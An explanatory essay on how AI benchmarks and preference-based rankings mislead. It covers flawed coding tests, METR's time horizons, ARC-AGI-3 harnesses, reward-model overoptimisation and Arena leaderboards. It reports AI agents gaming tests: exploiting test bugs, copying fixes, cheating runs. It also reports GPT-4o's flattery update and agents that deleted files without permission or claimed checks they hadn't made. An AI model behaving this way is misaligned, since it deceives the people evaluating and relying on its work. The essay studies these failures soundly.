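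The faults in the "broken" tasks can make a model's score too low or too high. Some tests were over-strict, and some descriptions omitted or contradicted what the tests required. But in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the engineers named tests that check too little as the most common fault. Adding the 30 per cent to a model's score therefore wouldn't correct it.

Scale AI, which made the benchmark, published a replacement with Reflection AI in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89. The combined share, 66 per cent, should not be read as an error rate, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the only task-specific change was to the files that control grading, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all of the project's tests.

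Another 119 repairs added a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions did not state. In one task, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name couldn't be read, agents reasonably returned the name of its folder, "Sample.app", but the tests required "Sample". No system had solved this task in the earlier version. Once the instructions included removing the ".app" ending, all five systems that tried again solved it.

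Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions and kept the tests, whereas Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests. Dan and colleagues checked the corrected instructions by having a second engineer write a solution from the text alone, which had to pass the tests. But fuller instructions make the task more a measure of how well an agent follows detailed requirements and less a measure of how well it works out what a short bug report implies. Looser tests keep the original task but may let wrong patches through.

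On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent, and the weakest of the eleven systems solved 87.2 per cent. Dan and colleagues conclude that small differences between the best systems no longer reflect ability. They also cut off the agents' internet access. In the earlier version, one model had copied solutions from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The models may still remember fixes from training, since the fixes are older than the models.

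Faulty tests also matter when developers train agents on such tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 training tasks. In the audit, a test counts as over-strict only if it rejects a concrete alternative fix, though language models still have to judge whether that fix is reasonable. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the audit.

### Patches that pass and are wrong

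Some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected had passed the tests without fixing the problem, so the tests were too weak. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called TestJack to find such patches automatically. A language model reads the task and a patch that passed, then writes new tests for requirements that the patch may violate. A test counts only if the original fix passes it and the patch fails it. A second model then checks, from the task description alone, that the tested behaviour is required.

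TestJack examined 4,487 successful attempts on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and rejected 34.4 per cent of them. This lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent. One task required a compressed file to be smaller than another, and the tests compared only their sizes. The agent's code cut off the end of the compressed file, making it one byte shorter than the other but unreadable.

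The second model's check is important because a patch can differ from the original fix without being wrong. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier tool that flagged any patch that behaved differently from the original fix. Human reviewers could confirm only 28.6 per cent of the flagged patches as incorrect. Comparing patches with the original fix can thus repeat the mistake of the over-strict tests and treat one programmer's choices as requirements.

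### Proofs in place of tests

Better tests still cover a limited number of inputs. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks include tasks with a formal specification, and that the AI system prove its program correct for every input. They illustrate the limits of testing with a formula. If a bug affects a share ε of all inputs and the tests are k random inputs, the chance that the bug goes unnoticed is:

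> (1 − ε)^k

A thousand random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing a bug that affects one input in 10,000. Programmers don't choose tests at random, and a well-chosen test can find a rare bug immediately. But no finite set of tests can rule out every bug in a program with unlimited inputs, whereas a proof can if the specification is right.

Their main evidence from real software is six bugs from SWE-bench, for which they wrote specifications in Lean. One bug is in a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that should list the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original one. For the sequence [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] itself, because this differs from the sorted version [0, 1] in both places. Only the fixed code satisfies the specification,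 which requires any candidate the function accepts to differ from the original at every position.

In all six cases, the faulty code had passed the project's test suite as it stood before the fix. But SWE-bench's hidden tests always include some that fail on the old code, so the benchmark would catch these bugs. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote the specifications after reading the bug reports, and chose the six cases from about twenty attempts. The cases show that short specifications (a median of 28 lines) can describe real bugs, but not that someone would have written them in time to catch those bugs.

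The specification for SymPy is also weak. It doesn't require the function to accept the real derangements, so a function that rejects every candidate would satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues left this requirement out deliberately, since they wanted only to separate the faulty code from the fix. A benchmark that used this specification to grade new code would have to add the requirement.

In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for the 189 problems in Verina, the Lean benchmark whose references had 16 known faults. The tests accepted 142 of the programs. Claude proved 29 of these correct but could not prove the other 113 either correct or incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the 113 are probably correct, so the result reflects a shortage of proofs more than weak tests. Specialised provers may already do better. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World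 Code Verification* (2026) cites a claim by the company Harmonic that its prover reached 96.8 per cent on a code verification benchmark in 2025.

Amrollahi and colleagues recognise that a model could exploit a vacuous specification. They argue that experts should review each specification once, when building the benchmark, and that a specification states exactly what it requires. This is an advantage over a test suite, where readers have to guess the author's intention from examples. But the faults in published reference specifications show that expert review doesn't catch everything.

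### What happened when a team tried it

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the SpecGen team) presents formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Proving facts about a whole project would be too hard, so the team modelled only the functions that the fix changes and stated assumptions about the rest. The original fix had to satisfy the specification, and the faulty code had to violate it. The verifier checks a version of the fix that it can process, and language models judge whether the actual Python patch does the same thing.

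They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help. The ranges cover three verification tools:

| What the agent receives besides the issue | Tasks on which the patch passes the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The places in the code that need to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
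| The correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Writing its own specification did not help the agent. When Ma and colleagues had language models audit such specifications, only 56 per cent passed. The most common fault, found in 42.5 per cent of them, was leaving out part of what the issue required. For instance, if a fix involves several functions but the specification describes only one, an agent can prove that its program meets the specification without solving the problem.

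The benefit of the correct specification is harder to interpret because the system that wrote the specifications could see the original fix and the hidden tests. It adjusted each specification until code that satisfied it would also pass those tests. If a test required an unstated detail, such as the "0-0-0" for an impossible date, the specification probably included it. Some of the ten-point gain may come from telling the agent what over-strict tests require. The English version, which contains no formal logic, raised the score at least as much.

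Ma and colleagues argue that only formal specifications protect against patches that pass the tests but are wrong. Under stricter checks, the success rate fell from 97.8 to 80.0 per cent with the English specification, but by less than one point with the formal ones. However, a language model checked the English version by searching for any input on which the patch and the original fix behave differently, while the verifier checked the formal versions against their specifications, which may permit such differences. The comparison would have been fairer if the same search had also covered the patches written from formal specifications.

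That search also cut the unaided agent's score from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent, rejecting about 32 per cent of the patches that had passed. It found these differences with tests written by a language model, not with proofs. The 32 per cent figure probably overstates the share of wrong patches, because the search did not check whether the issue required the original behaviour. Aggarwal and Hu cite another study that strengthened the tests for 30 leading agents and rejected about 20 per cent of their accepted patches.

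Proofs also can't cover everything that maintainers care about. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 22 failed with every tool because the original change had no effect that a precondition or postcondition could describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code. A maintainer may also send back a patch that provably fixes a bug because it is too verbose or too unlike the rest of the project, and many of the objections in METR's study were of this kind.

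## Task-length scores and how cheating is counted

METR, which ran the study of maintainers, also measures how long a task AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that METR's plot of time horizons helped build support for slowing AI development. But a program scores each run as a success or failure, and an agent can game that program as it can game a verifier.

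### From timed tasks to one number

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically make about four attempts per task. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

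The AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the probability of success p from the task length t:

> log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If p is 0.75, for example, the odds are 3 to 1. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The odds there are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so t = 2^(α/β).

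A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

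The suite contains few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, June 2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating for this OpenAI model than for any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the rules. It searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people review them before it changes a score.

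The horizon depends on what happens to those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

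Each treatment can mislead. Counting a cheating run as a failure underrates a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly. Discarding the run overrates a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are not typical. Counting it as a success gives credit for a solution that may not exist. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three treatments, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

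METR therefore based its overall judgement on other evidence. The long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared suggested that the model was not far beyond others in software and research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Four runs in an invented data set

A small example shows how the horizon can move so far. Suppose an agent succeeds in 36 of 40 runs on one-hour tasks. In eight runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through both success rates, so we can calculate the horizon by hand.

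The odds of success on one-hour tasks are 36 to 4, or 9. The odds on 16-hour tasks depend on the treatment of the four cheating runs:

| Treatment of the four runs | Successes on 16-hour tasks | Odds | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 8 | 1/3 | 6.3 hours |
| Discard | 2 of 4 | 1 | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 6 of 8 | 3 | 256 hours |

Task length doubles four times between one hour and 16 hours. If the four runs count as successes, the odds of success fall from 9 to 3 over those doublings, a factor of 3. Falling by another factor of 3, to 1, takes four more doublings, from 16 hours to 256. If the runs count as failures, the odds fall from 9 to 1/3, a factor of 27, and reach 1 after two-thirds of the four doublings, at about 6.3 hours.

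Relabelling four of the 48 runs therefore multiplies the horizon by 40. The extra successes flatten the curve, so it crosses one half at a much longer task length. Here the crossing is at 16 times the length of the longest task, where there are no data to constrain the curve. If the agent also made eight runs on 256-hour tasks and succeeded in one, the new curve would cross one half at about 32 hours, even with the cheating still counted as success.

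More 16-hour tasks would also bring the two results closer together, but only if cheating were rare. With 80 runs on these tasks, including 20 honest successes and the same four cheating runs, the horizon would be 6.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures and 7.4 hours if they counted as successes. If the agent cheated in half of the 80 runs, as it did in half of the original eight, the results would be as far apart as before, and the choice of how to count cheating would matter just as much.

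The 80 per cent time horizon, which METR also publishes, is less sensitive. In the example it stays within the range of the tasks, so it rises only from 2.0 hours to 7.7, about a factor of four.

Extra runs on the same long task add little information, as with the repeated runs on Google's bugs. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, when they would expect roughly 60 per cent if the runs were independent. If a model finds an exploit that works on a task, the way cheating is labelled could determine whether most of its runs on that task count as successes or failures.

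### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

A score can depend on how the test is set up, even when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Its scoring considers both whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gave two scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

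The results came from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves, and it determines how much the model retains from earlier turns. The Standard harness retains only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

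ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of them show the pattern, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
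| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is more than 35 points at every level. The harness also affected the score more than effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

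ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface, so a difference between two scores can't come from better software around one of the models. The 99.9 per cent score measures Astra together with OpenAI's context management, which is useful to anyone who will use both.

OpenAI had argued for such settings before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A shared interface can disadvantage a model designed to work with retained reasoning. Both scores are therefore legitimate, as long as nobody compares different models' scores across harnesses.

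Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, though only the 7.8 came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16 per cent on the leaderboard. If that is right, a near-perfect score with a specialised harness does little to distinguish one model from another.

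### Permitted success, any success and usefulness

A reader may look up a model's score to learn whether the model can do a task by permitted means, whether it can get a passing result by any means, or whether it would be useful at work. Of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's 11.3 hours comes closest to measuring what the model can do by permitted means. Both of Astra's scores also concern permitted means, under different conditions.

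The figure of over 270 hours counts any success, including by cheating. That matters for assessing risk, because an agent that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules too. But the figure is hard to interpret as a task length. An agent that exploits a bug in a test can score well without doing the required work, and the effort this takes may have little to do with how long the task would take a person.

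None of these scores directly measures usefulness at work. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its follow-up work found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the result as a whole. This fits the finding that the maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents working on the company's own research completed without help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. The success rate was therefore below one half on tasks much shorter than 11.3 hours. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most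 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from data of this kind that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

The comparison supports the direction of his claim more than any exact ratio, because OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, and their lengths and the success rates are estimates. Success without help is also only one part of how useful an agent is. In the same report, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. An agent that fails on its own half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work, especially if its mistakes are easy to spot.

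METR has since widened its tests in an update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks should help with the problem of extrapolation. The open-ended ones test judgement, and the models are still weaker at that than at coding. In one, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. People have to score such work because a program can't easily do it.

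## Human votes and reward models as measures of answer quality

When no program can score an answer, evaluators often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Public leaderboards now rank chatbots by these choices, and developers also use them to train the chatbots.

### From choices to scores

Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these leaderboards, is a website where a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes. The organisation behind it has been called LMSYS, LMArena and, most recently, Arena. A model's share of wins would be a poor ranking because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore fits a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. On Arena's scale, which comes from chess, the formula is:

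> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it 64 per cent of the time, and a model rated 20 points above, 53 per cent. Two models can be ranked even if they were never compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the formula predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1. This assumes that a single number describes how good a model is. If voters prefer A's code and C's jokes, the two models' ratings depend on how many visitors asked for code and how many asked for jokes.

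A reward model is a language model with an added output that scores an individual answer to a question with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have judged, until the preferred answer usually gets the higher score. They can then use it to score far more answers than people could read.

A vote doesn't record why someone preferred an answer, whether they checked its facts, or whether its advice later worked. People can also choose answers that only appear to be what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

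### Too much optimisation against a reward model

Gao and colleagues studied how answer quality changes as developers optimise harder against a reward model. Asking people to judge answers at every step would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

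They optimised either by reinforcement learning, the kind of training that SpecRL used for specifications, or by best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the model's answers from where they started, the team used the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is 0 if they are identical. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

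> Best-of-n: true score = d(a − b·d)
>
> Reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. As d increases, the true score rises from 0 and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising, eventually by a roughly constant amount for each unit of d.

Take best-of-n with the invented values a = 2 and b = 0.25, and suppose the proxy score rises by 2.5 per unit:

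| d | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 |

The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 4 and returns to 0 at d = a/b = 8, where the answers are no better than at the start. Someone who saw only the proxy score would think the answers had improved throughout.

These values make the arithmetic easy but are larger than best-of-n can reach in practice. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million answers per question. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, or d of about 3.2, and the true score had already begun to fall for some of their proxies. They had chosen the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000.

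Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their true score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The formulas describe the decline but don't explain it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal:

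- **Regressional:** choosing the highest values of an imperfect measure also selects for its errors.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the person optimising changes something in a way that raises the measure but breaks its connection to the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different goal exploits the measure that others rely on.

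Gao and colleagues link the first two to their constants. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent random error, both follow a bell curve, and the error's variance is a quarter of the true score's. Then, on average, 80 per cent of any rise in the proxy reflects a rise in the true score. The invented example starts with the same ratio, as the true score rises by 2 points for every 2.5 points of proxy score. This kind of error makes the proxy overstate the improvement, but the true score never falls as the proxy rises.

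They mainly attribute the fall, which b represents, to the extremal kind. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length and keep favouring it after extra length stops helping. Rare, large errors can also do harm if they occur often enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors.

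### What later work confirmed and changed

The problem remains when developers train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

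Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons behind the reward model, the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to:

> √(the smaller of K and log M)

While K is smaller than log M, the improvement grows in proportion to d, as it does at the start of the best-of-n curve. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data limits the improvement, and further optimisation may only exploit the proxy's errors. Because this limit depends on the logarithm of M, adding data raises it slowly. If the improvement followed the square root of log M exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40 per cent.

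Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best true score, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. This test also used an artificial judge, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for human preferences.

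In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model for legal reasoning raised its proxy reward but lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out questions with known right answers. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only 4. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy fell early in training, dropping from 50 to 33 per cent on a smaller set between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose.

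One remedy is to collect new human judgements during training and build a new reward model from them. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining add b·d·log k to the true score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

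### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Best-of-n selection can also happen between whole models. A company can enter several versions of a model on a leaderboard under code names and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena and counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Meta tested all of its versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

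Choosing the highest-scoring version inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating depends partly on luck in the votes. The team showed this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

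LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It notes that the scores of the two identical copies don't contradict each other, because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher score still benefits from luck. LMArena also says that it lets any company test as many versions as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

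The two sides disagree widely about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates from its simulation that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, an amount the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

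The experiment with identical copies allows a rough estimate of how much luck alone can raise a score. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If a company entered 27 identical models with margins that wide, the best would on average score about 20 points too high, equivalent to winning 53 per cent of votes instead of 50. This advantage is modest, but enough to pass several closely ranked models. It shrinks as new votes arrive, and about half of it is left once there are as many new votes as old ones.

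In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the lucky part is regressional. It is also partly adversarial, since the company wants a high rank while the organisers want an accurate one. LMArena promised that if more than 10 versions had been tested in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. New votes correct for luck, but not for a version that wins by appealing to voters in ways unrelated to quality. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model, which is true only if "better" means preferred by voters.

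*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which could help them appeal to voters, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7 per cent. When the team trained models on more Arena data, the models' win rate on a test called ArenaHard more than doubled, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and doesn't represent the live site. The experiment still shows that training on this kind of data can raise one score without improving a model generally, but how much it would raise a rating based on human votes is unknown.

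Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere, which entered the test models for the study, competes on the leaderboard that LMArena runs.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The votes in the Arena dispute ranked finished models, but OpenAI also used user feedback in training an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

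The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements of how much each change contributed.

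Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Experts who tried it by hand | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Like the new reward, it mostly measured how much people liked the answers at the time, so it wasn't an independent check. If the reward had made the model more flattering, that would probably have appeared as an improvement in the trial. The experts were judging something else, but their doubts were vague and unquantified.

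OpenAI doesn't use Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, but the causal and extremal kinds fit its account best. A helpful answer and an agreeable one can both earn a thumbs-up, and in ordinary conversations many answers are both. Training that makes a model more agreeable raises its ratings without making it more helpful, which is the causal kind. If training continues until the model agrees with nearly everything, its answers fall outside the range in which a thumbs-up was a reasonable sign of quality, which is the extremal kind. The adversarial kind fits less well because nothing in the account suggests that anyone manipulated the ratings.

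The case also involves a problem that Gao and colleagues deliberately left out of their experiment, where the gold model's verdict was correct by definition and only the proxy could be wrong. When an answer flatters people, their verdict can be wrong too, so a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still reward flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the matter, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

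OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release, even when its metrics are good.

### The case for asking people

Preference data is still useful because much of what people ask of a chatbot can't be checked automatically. A verifier can test a contract for `max`, but no tool can establish whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation suits a beginner. The person who asked for the letter or explanation can at least say which of two versions they prefer.

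Moderate optimisation for people's choices also tends to help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose before it fell. It is hard in practice to know when to stop. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Replacing the voters with an AI judge would be cheaper but would introduce other errors. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70 per cent more often than people prefer those answers.

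### Correcting the votes

A leaderboard can adjust the votes instead of replacing them. LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists between two answers. If longer answers win more often whichever model writes them, the formula attributes those wins to length instead of to the model. With this correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on difficult questions.

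*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, added emojis and emotional tone to the formula that corrects the ranking for style. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones in 64 per cent of comparisons, equivalent to a 100-point lead in the ranking. But length had by far the largest effect in the formula, and including length and formatting reduced the estimated gap between very positive and neutral answers by about 40 per cent. After the full correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

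Such a correction can take away credit a model deserves, because some long answers win by containing more useful information. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate a cheerful tone from other qualities that may accompany it. Their correction also misses the kind of flattery that caused trouble in GPT-4o. The AI system that classified the tone had instructions to ignore the user's messages, so it couldn't detect whether an answer agreed with a user's mistake, which even an answer in a neutral tone can do.

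Adjusting a leaderboard also doesn't protect training. In the 2024 study of direct training on people's choices, a correction for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Arena's more recent work adds separate measures of what voters may overlook. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. In October it published an index of how 27 models behaved in 90,000 sessions of real work. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't, and a user who saw only the finished answer might well have voted for it.

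Arena has also trained image generators on 5 million human votes together with explicit lists of criteria. One of them, a version of FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's image leaderboard. That leaderboard ranks images by votes, so the result shows that people liked the pictures, but it doesn't show how much the criteria contributed or whether the pictures met them.
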